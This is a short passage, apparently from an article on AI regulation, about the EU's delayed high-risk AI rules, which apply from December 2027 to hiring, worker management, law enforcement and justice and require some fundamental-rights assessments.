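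The EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems will come closer to covering the institutions in the matrix. From December 2, 2027, they will apply to AI used in hiring, managing workers, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Some organizations will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. The assessment would at least require someone to consider the job applicant or defendant, who may never talk to the AI that affects them.
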